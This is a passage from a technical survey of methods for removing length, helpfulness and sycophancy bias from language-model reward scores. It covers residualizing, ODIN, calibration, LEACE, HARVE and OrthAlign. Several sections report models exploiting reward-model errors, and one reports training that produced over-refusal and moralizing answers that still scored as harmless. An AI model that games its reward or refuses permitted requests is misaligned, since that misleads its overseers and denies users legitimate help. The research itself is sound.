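r_i′ = r_i − λ_i·r_verbose.

They chose each λ_i so that the adjusted rating had a Spearman (rank) correlation of zero with verbosity on UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated answers. If g_i is the weight on rating i, the total becomes

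Σ g_i·r_i − (Σ g_i·λ_i)·r_verbose.

Like any fixed subtraction, this one only changes the weight on the subtracted signal. In a worked example from the model's documentation on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the final weight on verbosity is −0.109. The gating layer could not have produced a negative weight by itself, so the subtraction has an effect here that tuning the weights would not.

The safety rating, from BeaverTails, goes through the same adjustment. ArmoRM therefore adjusts a safety score in practice, but for verbosity rather than helpfulness. UltraFeedback is an odd dataset for measuring how safety varies with verbosity, because its own ratings cover instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. A λ chosen using ordinary answers may be wrong for refusals.

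ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether reward models can pick the better of two answers. A conventional reward model of the same size scored 83.6. On the safety portion, the scores were 92.2 and 87.8. These gains don't show that the subtraction helped, because ArmoRM also differs in its training data and gating layer, and the main text gives no results for a version without the subtraction.

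### ODIN: a separate output for length

Instead of correcting a finished reward model, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, remove length while training it. Their model has two outputs, or heads: a quality score r_Q and a length score r_L. The two heads share the same internal features, and training minimizes

ranking loss on (r_Q + r_L) + |ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length) + |W_Q·W_L|,

where ρ is the correlation across a training batch, and W_Q and W_L are the weights that turn the features into each score. The ranking loss is the Bradley-Terry loss, applied to the sum of the two heads. The correlation terms, which the researchers add up for the chosen and rejected answers, push the length head toward a perfect correlation with length and the quality head toward none. The last term pushes the two sets of weights toward being perpendicular. Reinforcement learning then uses only the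 quality head.

On comparisons from the OpenAssistant dataset, removing length from the reward scores reduced the correlation between reward and length from 0.45 to −0.03, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. When the better answer was the longer one, accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.4%. When the better answer was shorter, it rose from 39.3% to 45.4%, which is still worse than chance.

People preferred the longer answer in 66% of these test pairs. Combining the figures shows that the quality head preferred it in about 73% and the ordinary reward model in about 78%. The quality head therefore still favored longer answers despite the near-zero correlation. This may be because Chen and colleagues calculated the correlation over batches that mix prompts, while each test pair compares two answers to the same prompt.

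Models trained with ODIN still improved. GPT-4 and a group of eight student raters both preferred them to models matched for average length but trained with a fixed penalty per token. Chen and colleagues explain that the penalty needed to remove the correlation between reward and length keeps changing as training changes the model's answers. The slope of safety on helpfulness can change in the same way.

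*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) replaces raw length with a fitted curve. The method switches every eight steps between fitting a model that predicts reward from length and training the reward model to keep its rewards uncorrelated with those predictions.

### Subtracting a curve after training

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct the scores of existing reward models without retraining them. They assume that each score is the sum of true quality and a bias that depends only on length. They estimate the bias in four steps:

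1. For each response, find the other responses closest to it in length.
2. Fit a straight line of score against length through them, giving the closest ones the most weight.
3. Give less weight to responses far from the line, refit, and repeat.
4. Subtract the line's predicted score from the response's actual score.

Together the predictions form a smooth curve, so the method can handle a bias that levels off for very long answers. Calibrating 300,000 responses takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

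Across 33 reward models, the average strength of the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. RewardBench scores rose by an average of 2.93 points, or 3.11 when the researchers also applied a fixed length penalty. When they used calibrated scores rather than the original scores to choose training examples for two chat models, length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval were about 7 to 10 points higher, and the models lost less ability on eight general benchmarks.

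The method assumes that true quality is, on average, unrelated to length. If it is related, the curve includes some real quality, and subtracting the curve removes that quality too. The assumption fails on RewardBench, where always choosing the shorter answer is right 60% of the time. Huang and colleagues found that subtracting 1.4 times the curve worked best there.

That multiple has a simple interpretation. Suppose that scores rise with length at a rate of bias + truth, where "bias" is the reward model's unwarranted preference for length and "truth" is how quickly real quality changes with length. The right multiple of the observed slope to subtract is then

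bias / (bias + truth).

Subtracting 1 times the observed slope of reward on length is right only when the true slope of quality on length is zero. Subtracting 1.4 times the observed slope is right only when the true slope is −0.4 times the observed one, so that quality falls as answers get longer.

### When the correction goes too far

Efforts to remove length bias have sometimes reversed it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on math problems from GSM8K. For each problem, a language model wrote a correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length, and a wordier version of the correct one. The wordy answers averaged 477 words, compared with 171 for the concise ones.

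A reward model unaffected by wordiness would prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer was concise or wordy. An older model based on DeBERTa favored wordiness, but several newer models penalized it, sometimes enough to prefer a concise wrong answer to a wordy correct one. Fein and colleagues link the penalty to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers, but did not retrain the models to check.

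One of the newer models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, shows how misleading a correlation can be. Its scores still had a rank correlation of 0.27 with length on a broad benchmark. A developer looking only at that figure would subtract length from the scores, which would increase the penalty on wordy correct answers. Longer answers on that benchmark may simply have been better. (Fein and colleagues propose removing a direction from the model's internal features instead, which did better than the calibration by Huang and colleagues at choosing among many answers to one prompt.)

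A uniform correction can also remove a preference that people really have. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that some questions call for long answers. They tested several reward models on WebGPT comparisons, which they split into length-sensitive and length-neutral groups by the relative lengths of the chosen and rejected answers.

| Reward model | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, length-sensitive pairs | Accuracy, length-neutral pairs |
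|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 62% | 81% | 36% |
| Data balanced for length | 59% | 56% | 63% |
| ODIN | 58% | 55% | 61% |
| Length weighted by prompt | 63% | 70% | 53% |

Because the researchers used length to form the groups, any method that reduces the preference for long answers would probably do worse on one group and better on the other. The overall accuracy is more informative, and it fell under both uniform corrections. The last row is Bu and colleagues' method, which keeps a length score but uses a third head to set its weight based on the prompt. In comparisons made after reinforcement learning, GPT-4o rated this method's answers better than the uncorrected model's 37% of the time and worse 28% of the time. It rated ODIN's answers better 28% of the time and worse 31% of the time.

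### From length to helpfulness

If two answers contain the same information and are equally clear, few developers would prefer the longer one. A developer can therefore give length a zero or negative weight without giving up anything they want. Helpfulness is different because the developer has deliberately given it a positive weight, and the subtraction would change that weight.

Removing length from reward scores assumes that response quality has no real relationship with length, which is only approximately true. Assuming no relationship between helpfulness and safety is much less plausible, because they can rise together or conflict for real reasons. If the safety reward measures only safety, it has no bias, so nothing should be subtracted from it.

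Residualizing can make rater bias worse when the bias and the true relationship between safety and helpfulness have opposite signs. Suppose that true safety on dangerous requests falls by 0.6 for each point of helpfulness, h, but safety raters mistakenly add 0.2 per point because they like useful answers, so the observed slope is −0.4. Correcting the raters' mistake requires subtracting 0.2·h, but residualizing adds 0.4·h. The adjusted score then overstates safety by 0.6 per point of helpfulness, up from 0.2 before the adjustment. This is the same error as penalizing length further in a reward model that already penalizes it too much.

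Subtracting even length can be risky when the score being adjusted is a safety reward. Singhal and colleagues found a correlation of −0.3 between length and harmlessness. If both variables have unit variance, removing this correlation would add 0.3 to the safety score for each standard deviation of extra length. Detailed instructions for causing harm, two standard deviations longer than average, would gain 0.6, while a refusal one standard deviation shorter than average would lose 0.3. If refusals score well because they are safer, the correlation is not a bias and the developer should not remove it.

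Response length can also be measured exactly by counting words or tokens, whereas a helpfulness score is another model's estimate, and training can exploit its errors. For example, if the language model learns to raise its helpfulness score by presenting answers as lists, and the slope is negative, the lists also raise the adjusted safety score, even though the answers have become neither more useful nor safer. ArmoRM has a similar risk because it subtracts a predicted verbosity rating instead of a word count.

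It is easy to collect long and short answers to the same question, as Fein and colleagues did, but fully helpful and harmless answers to a request for dangerous instructions may not exist. Without them, a regression can't separate the effect of helpfulness on the safety raters from the harm that the helpful details do. If harmful answers are also the most helpful ones, the regression attributes their low safety scores to helpfulness, and the correction raises those scores despite the harm. This problem is closely parallel to the truncation trick on AlpacaEval.

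The mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. Overcorrecting for length can make a reward model prefer a concise wrong answer, which is a serious fault in a math tutor. When the slope is negative, overcorrecting for helpfulness rewards a model for complying with dangerous requests.

To test a safety reward for length bias, a developer can use the edited pairs described earlier, padding a refusal with harmless sentences and scoring both versions. If the padding changes the score, they can subtract that effect. Testing for the effect of helpfulness in the same way requires pairs that differ in usefulness but are equally harmful, and these are hard to write for dangerous requests.

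## Linear concept erasure compared with residualizing

Linear concept erasure edits a reward model's features, the numbers from which it computes its score, so that no linear predictor can recover a chosen concept from them. Residualizing instead subtracts from the finished score. Researchers developed linear concept erasure mainly to keep attributes such as gender out of a classifier's decisions. When helpfulness and safety scores come from the same features, one erasure method gives exactly the same safety score as residualizing. Other methods can leave the overlap between the two scores in place or destroy the safety score.

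### Iterative null-space projection

*Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative null-space projection (INLP). To remove a yes-or-no concept, such as whether a response is more helpful than average, INLP works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the features.
2. Remove the direction in the features that the classifier relies on.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until no classifier beats guessing.

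One round is rarely enough, because several directions may each reveal part of the concept. Each round guarantees only that the latest classifier stops working. If a new classifier trained in the next round also fails, that is evidence that the concept is gone.

Each round of INLP also removes any other information the features contain in that direction. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds of INLP with a single projection along the difference between two groups' average features. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and changed the similarities between other words less, but INLP did better on WEAT, a test of biased word associations.

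### LEACE

*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) classes INLP as predictive erasure, because it works by defeating trained predictors. Least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE, works on covariances and needs no rounds. *LEACE* (2023) proves that three conditions are equivalent:

- No linear predictor of the concept does better than a constant guess, under any convex loss.
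- The average feature vector is the same for every class of the concept.
- Every feature has zero covariance with the concept.

The last condition is easy to impose directly. LEACE's closed form is

x′ = x − W⁻¹PW(x − x̄),

where x̄ is the average feature vector, Σ is the covariance matrix of the features, and W = Σ^(−1/2) is the whitening matrix. P is the projection onto the directions that covary with the concept after whitening. In words, LEACE whitens the features, picks out the part that covaries with the concept, undoes the whitening and subtracts the result. (If some features are redundant, pseudoinverses replace the inverses.)

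Many linear edits would bring the covariance to zero. LEACE makes the smallest one, measured by the average squared distance between the old features and the new.

For a concept that is a single number z, the formula simplifies. Let c be the vector of covariances between each feature and z. Then

x′ = x − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − x̄)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c].

### Erasing a helpfulness score

Suppose that a multi-head reward model such as ArmoRM computes h = u·x and s = v·x, where u and v are the weight vectors of the two heads, and that a developer uses LEACE to erase h. Setting z = h gives

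c = Σu

cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − x̄) = h − h̄

cᵀΣ⁻¹c = uᵀΣu = Var(h).

The edited features are therefore x − Σu·(h − h̄)/Var(h). Applying the unchanged safety head to them gives

s′ = v·x′ = s − [vᵀΣu / Var(h)]·(h − h̄) = s − b·(h − h̄),

because vᵀΣu is the covariance of s and h. This is the residualized safety reward, intercept included. The result is pure algebra, so it holds for safety rewards as much as for any others, and adding the original helpfulness score back produces the same change of weights as ordinary residualizing.

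The developer has to take that helpfulness score from the original features, because the helpfulness head returns h̄ for every response on the edited ones. If the developer added both heads' scores from the edited features, the effective weight on helpfulness would be −w_s·b, so with a positive slope, training would penalize helpful answers.

LEACE needs a covariance matrix for thousands of features, while residualizing with s − b·h needs only two scores per response. If both scores already exist, erasure has no advantage. Erasure is useful when a developer has examples of a concept but no score for it, or when later layers of a network will take the edited features as input.

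The earlier warning about pooling prompts applies here too. To get the within-prompt slope, the developer must subtract each prompt's average features before computing Σ.

### Plain projection

A simpler edit removes the direction u itself:

x′ = x − u·(u·x)/|u|²

s′ = s − (u·v/|u|²)·h.

In plain projection, the multiple of h depends on the angle between the two weight vectors, whereas in residualizing it depends on the covariance of the scores. If the vectors are perpendicular, projection leaves the safety score unchanged, even if the two scores are strongly correlated.

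Projection can also create a correlation where there was none. Suppose one feature has variance 1, another has variance 2, and their covariance is −1. If helpfulness is the first feature and safety is the sum of both, the two scores are uncorrelated. Projection removes the first feature, so the safety score becomes the second feature alone, which has a correlation of −0.71 with helpfulness.

Nadaf's measurements suggest that the difference could matter in practice. The helpfulness and safety directions in ArmoRM had a positive cosine, so plain projection would subtract a positive multiple of helpfulness from safety. On dangerous requests, the two scores may well be negatively correlated, in which case residualizing would add a positive multiple of helpfulness to safety.

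Suppose two features, h and s, have unit variance and a correlation of −0.5. The table shows the results of applying each method to responses A (h = 2, s = −1.5) and B (h = 0.5, s = 0.5) from earlier, then adding the original helpfulness score with equal weight.

| Edit to the features | Safety score afterwards | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | s | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Projection along u | s | 0.50 | 1.00 |
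| INLP, two rounds | 0 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Projection along c | 0.8s + 0.4h | 1.60 | 1.10 |
| LEACE | s + 0.5h | 1.50 | 1.25 |

INLP damages the safety reward the most. Its first round removes the helpfulness feature, but the safety feature still predicts helpfulness because the two are correlated, so the second round removes the safety feature too, leaving only helpfulness in the total reward.

Projecting along c, the direction that covaries with helpfulness, also makes the safety score uncorrelated with h. With only two features, every score uncorrelated with h is a multiple of s − b·h. With more features, these scores can rank responses differently. LEACE gives the one closest to the original safety score.

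### Preserving the covariance with safety

Erasing helpfulness can remove safety information that varies with it. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) addresses this general problem with a method called SPLINCE. Like LEACE, SPLINCE makes the features' covariance with the unwanted concept zero and changes the features as little as possible. Unlike LEACE, it also keeps their covariance with a chosen task exactly the same.

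This sounds like a way to decorrelate safety from helpfulness without losing any safety information. Suppose a developer erases h and preserves the covariance with s. Working through the formula, the safety head then gives

s′ = (s − b·(h − h̄)) / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the two scores. SPLINCE therefore produces the same residual as LEACE and enlarges it. The part of safety that helpfulness predicts is still gone, and the rest counts for more to make up the covariance.

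The enlargement can change which response wins. At a correlation of −0.5, it multiplies the residual by 1.33, which gives A a total of 1.33 and B a total of 1.50, so B is ahead again, as in the plain sum. With equal weights and unit variances, a negative correlation never raises the effective weight on helpfulness above 1.25 times the weight on safety, so A never overtakes B.

Positive correlations cause more problems. The effective weight on helpfulness becomes negative once the correlation exceeds 0.62, and at a correlation of 0.9 the multiplier is 5.3, which magnifies any noise in the residual.

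Holstege and colleagues tested SPLINCE on attributes such as gender, not on rewards. It did better than LEACE on Bias in Bios, a set of short biographies used to predict people's professions, and on Winobias, a test of gender stereotypes.

### When erasure and residualizing differ

The match between LEACE and residualizing depends on h being a linear readout of the same features as s. If the helpfulness score comes from a separate reward model, or the developer erases a human label such as "helpful", LEACE can remove only what the safety model's features reveal about it. Let ẑ be the best linear prediction of the concept z from those features. The safety score becomes

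s′ = s − [Cov(s, z) / Var(ẑ)]·(ẑ − average ẑ).

The developer has in effect residualized against the predicted label. The new score is uncorrelated with the label but may still correlate with the helpfulness reward. Suppose that s, h and ẑ all have unit variance, that s correlates at −0.5 with h and −0.2 with ẑ, and that h correlates at 0.8 with ẑ. Erasing the label then weakens the correlation between safety and helpfulness only from −0.5 to −0.35.

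Retraining the safety head on the edited features can also make erasure give a different score from residualizing. Any linear head on those features gives a score that is uncorrelated with h, but that score may not equal s − b·h. If s was the least-squares fit to a set of safety labels, a least-squares refit to the same labels on the edited features does give s − b·h. Reward models usually train on the Bradley-Terry loss, and refitting with that loss generally doesn't give the residual.

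Holstege and colleagues prove that all projections that remove the same directions lead to the same predictions if the head is retrained without a penalty on large weights and the loss has a single best solution. LEACE and SPLINCE would then be interchangeable. The choice between them matters when the original head is kept or the retraining penalizes large weights.

After LEACE, a nonlinear head can still recover information about the scores h. If the scores are symmetric around their average, a feature equal to (h − h̄)² has zero covariance with h, so LEACE leaves it unchanged. A small neural network could use that feature to distinguish responses with ordinary scores from those with extreme ones.

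Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, observed a similar failure in DINOv2, an image model. They applied LEACE at layer 9 to hide whether a bird stood against land or water, while the rest of the network kept training. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a new linear classifier then scored 0.59 at detecting the background, and a nonlinear one scored more than 0.98. LEACE had made the average features equal for the two backgrounds, but the way the features varied together still differed between them. Two layers later, linear classifiers could detect the background again.

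Researchers are developing erasure methods that also guard against nonlinear predictors recovering the concept. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) trains separate erasers at different strengths, because removing more of the concept can also remove information needed for the task.

### Removing length from inside a reward model

Fein and colleagues applied erasure to five reward models. To find a length direction, they took the average features of wordy correct answers to math problems, subtracted the average features of concise correct answers, and scaled the difference to a unit vector p. They then replaced the features x with x − (p·x)·p.

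For a linear head with weight vector w, this edit changes the reward from r to

r − (w·p)·(p·x).

Linear concept erasure also subtracts a multiple, but that multiple is set by w·p, which measures how strongly the head responds to the length direction. A regression slope would also include any tendency of longer answers in the sample to be better.

The difference shows up in a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI that penalized wordiness too much. Removing the direction raised the model's accuracy on wordy correct answers from 56.2% to 75.5%, and raised the rank correlation between its scores and length on the RewardBench2 benchmark from 0.37 to 0.44. Residualizing against length would have pushed that correlation toward zero.

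Fein and colleagues also compared their edit with Huang and colleagues' length calibration in best-of-N sampling. For each of 293 AlpacaEval prompts, they sampled 64 responses and built a new length direction from the two longest and two shortest. They tested both methods on 512 other prompts, again with 64 responses each. The win rates below compare the responses picked by each corrected reward model with those picked by the original model.

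| Reward model | Correlation with length: original | Direction removed | Calibrated | Win rate: direction removed | Win rate: calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.005 | 0.048 | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | 0.087 | −0.065 | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | 0.032 | −0.138 | 51.7% | 48.2% |
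| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | 0.041 | −0.228 | 51.8% | 51.2% |

Removing the direction cut the average strength of the within-prompt correlation from 0.10 to 0.04, while calibration raised it slightly, to 0.12. But calibration did reduce the correlation across all prompts pooled, from 0.32 to 0.04, as its designers intended.

The comparison is better evidence for within-prompt estimates than for editing features. Fein and colleagues built their direction from responses to the same prompt, while calibration used a pooled curve. They did not test a simple regression on within-prompt differences, which might have done as well.

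The gains in answer quality were also uneven. On math problems, average best-of-N accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, entirely because DeBERTa improved by 3.6 points. Removing the length direction from the math answers lowered average accuracy on RewardBench2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. That benchmark includes safety comparisons, and the average could hide a larger change on them.

In another experiment, they removed directions that hold real information. They added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and checked whether the reward model preferred high confidence when the answer was correct. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. For Skywork-Llama-8B, whose preferences already tracked correctness better, removing them lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13. Removing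 only half of each direction left that model's correlation at 0.35.

### Right and wrong agreement with the user

Fein and colleagues had less success with sycophancy, the tendency to favor answers that agree with the user. They built a direction from answers that agreed or disagreed with a user's suggestion, removed it, and measured two rates. Wrongful agreement is how often a reward model that would otherwise choose correctly switches to the user's wrong answer. Rightful agreement is how often one that would otherwise choose incorrectly switches to the user's correct answer.

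| Reward model and questions | Wrongful agreement, before | After | Rightful agreement, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B, BigBench | 36.5% | 16.0% | 57.0% | 16.8% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B, BigBench | 30.5% | 17.7% | 35.9% | 16.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B, MMLU | 50.0% | 36.2% | 82.6% | 37.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B, GSM8K | 75.6% | 88.7% | 96.3% | 27.6% |

Across five reward models and four sets of questions, the edit never improved both rates. Rightful agreement fell in 18 of the 20 cases, and wrongful agreement rose slightly in the other two.

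The reward models' features contain little linear information about whether agreement is rightful or wrongful, so a linear edit can do little to separate the two. A linear classifier for telling them apart scored between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. For length, the same kind of classifier scored between 0.84 and 1.00, and removing one direction from the features brought its score close to chance for most of the models.

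Agreement is good or bad depending on whether the user is right, so a direction that represents agreement in general includes both good and bad agreement. Safety signals are similar, in that a detailed answer should get a high reward when the request is benign and a low one when it is dangerous, and a refusal should get the reverse. A developer who removed a refusal direction from a safety reward to reduce over-refusal could also remove the credit for refusing dangerous requests. Erasing helpfulness from the safety features likewise treats useful detail the same way whether the request is benign or dangerous.

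This argument infers from sycophancy to safety. Fein and colleagues did not remove refusal or helpfulness from a safety score, and a safety model may separate rightful from wrongful refusals more clearly than these models separate the two kinds of agreement. Before removing anything, a developer could check this by training a linear classifier on the safety model's features to distinguish the two kinds of refusal.

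### Editing the reward head

With a linear head, there is no need to edit the features of every response. If P is an orthogonal projection onto the unwanted directions, then

w·(x − αPx) = (w − αPw)·x,

so changing the head's weights once has the same effect. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, use this to make reward models harder to fool. They collected 1,203 pairs of responses in which one is sound and the other has a flaw that might escape notice, such as fake authority or missing caveats. For each model's weakest categories, they found training pairs in which the model preferred the flawed response, averaged the differences in features, and reduced the head's response to the resulting directions.

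Across eight reward models, this raised the rate of correct choices in the targeted categories by an average of 21.1 percentage points. The best α was above 1 for every model, ranging from 1.1 to 2.5. An α of 1 gives the unwanted directions no weight in the head, while 2.5 penalizes them one and a half times as strongly as the head originally rewarded them. HARVE therefore tunes a negative weight instead of only erasing the directions, which a developer can do only with examples of what the reward model should prefer.

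In HARVE's safety comparisons on the hard part of RM-Bench, average accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.0% on requests that call for a refusal and from 64.6% to 69.6% on requests that call for an answer. Two of the eight models got worse on requests that call for an answer, by 3 and 6 points. These figures show that a developer can edit a reward head without generally harming its safety judgments, at least when the unwanted directions represent flaws. Helpfulness is not a flaw, so the results provide little evidence about the effects of removing it.

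A follow-up by the same lead author comes closer to LEACE. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, compute c, the covariance of the features with an attribute such as length or confidence, and edit the head to

w′ = w − λ·(w·c / c·c)·c.

At λ = 1, the new reward has zero covariance with the attribute on the data used to compute c. The formula leaves out LEACE's whitening step, so it generally changes the reward more than necessary. For each attribute, the researchers choose the λ that changes rewards the most while keeping the loss of accuracy within a fixed limit. They pick which attributes to correct for each new dataset.

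BiasReducer raised average accuracy on three tests of bias by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points. It also used its edited models to select responses with best-of-N and to train with GRPO, while HARVE did neither. The resulting answers were less wordy and less sycophantic, and an independent judge model rated their quality about the same. The attributes studied did not include helpfulness or safety.

### Features that grow back

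So far, the features have stayed fixed after the edit. If training continues, the network can rebuild what the developer removed. Fel and colleagues analyze this in a small linear model with one unwanted feature, x_bad, and several wanted ones. An encoder turns the inputs into internal features, a fixed projection P removes the direction that represents x_bad, and a head with weights w reads the rest. During training, the encoder's weights on x_bad change at the rate

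−(Pw)·average(δ·x_bad),

where δ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's output. If x_bad would help reduce the loss, this average is not zero, and the encoder starts to represent x_bad again immediately. The new representation grows along Pw, the direction that the head already uses to read the wanted features.

Repeating the erasure can then remove part of the wanted features too, because they now share a direction with the unwanted ones. In a slightly larger simulated network, Fel and colleagues recomputed the projection at regular intervals. The best possible accuracy was 80.6% with the unwanted feature and 65.2% without it. When they waited 20 steps or more between updates, a new erasure cut accuracy to about 50%, well below the 65.2% possible with the wanted features alone.

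More frequent updates did not solve this. With an update at least every ten steps, a linear classifier could no longer detect the unwanted feature, but accuracy stayed at 80%. The network had encoded the feature in a nonlinear form and was still using it. These simulations used a single random seed.

In most reinforcement learning, the reward model stays frozen, so it can't relearn an erased helpfulness score. But if a developer keeps training the safety model with the erasure in place, and helpfulness helps predict the safety labels, the training loss favors relearning the score. Erasing it again could also remove safety information.

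Fel and colleagues instead propose letting the model represent a concept but penalizing its output for relying on it. They tried this while training the OLMo-3-7B language model on preference data that otherwise made it more sycophantic. Penalizing reliance on a sycophancy direction kept sycophancy near its starting level and preserved almost all the other gains from training. However, they measured sycophancy by how often the model changed its answer after a user objected. That measure also counts sensible corrections, so the result doesn't show that the method separates justified from unjustified agreement.

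They also tested a linear direction as a real safety reward. They computed the direction from a frozen copy of Mistral-7B by subtracting the average features of safe answers from those of harmful ones, then trained the model to produce responses that scored low along it. Harmfulness on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 0.70 to 0.01 on a 0-to-1 scale. The model also answered fewer of the harmless questions in XSTest, down from 98% to 80%, the minimum they allowed when choosing a version of the model. With longer training, the answers turned into moralizing passages or repeated refusals that still scored as harmless.

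A single direction can therefore hold enough safety information to change a model's behavior, but training on it also rewards needless refusals. Fel and colleagues limited this side effect by penalizing drift from the original model. They did not erase helpfulness from the direction or add a helpfulness reward.

### Orthogonal updates are not uncorrelated rewards

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OrthAlign*, also use orthogonal projection to reduce conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, but they apply it to changes in the language model's parameters. They first train the model on one preference, such as safety, and use singular value decomposition to find the directions in which its weight matrices changed most. When they train on the next preference, they confine the updates to the remaining directions:

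ΔW_new = ÛÛᵀ·(gradient of the new objective),

where the columns of Û span the directions still available. To decide how many to make available, they test how far changes in those directions would shift the safety reward and keep that shift within a set tolerance.

If the safety score depends only on the protected directions, a small update for helpfulness does not change that score, to a first approximation. This does not determine whether responses that score well for helpfulness also score well for safety. OrthAlign does not change the rewards or their correlation. Its projection resembles OGPSA's, which removes part of a safety gradient to protect general abilities.

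OrthAlign's results do include measures of safety. Lin and colleagues trained a Llama-3 model for harmlessness, helpfulness and truthfulness on two preference datasets.

| Training | UltraFeedback: harmless | UltraFeedback: helpful | HelpSteer2: harmless | HelpSteer2: helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.7% | 50.0% | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Direct preference optimization | 52.7% | 70.9% | 51.9% | 72.9% |
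| OrthAlign | 87.3% | 71.6% | 91.3% | 68.8% |

OrthAlign made the model far more harmless than ordinary preference optimization did on both datasets. Helpfulness was about the same on UltraFeedback and four points lower on HelpSteer2. The gains show that protecting earlier safety training can work, but they are not evidence for residualizing, because Lin and colleagues never subtracted one reward from another. Even if a developer residualizes the safety reward, training for helpfulness can still undo safety training, since training on uncorrelated rewards can change the same parameters in opposite directions.
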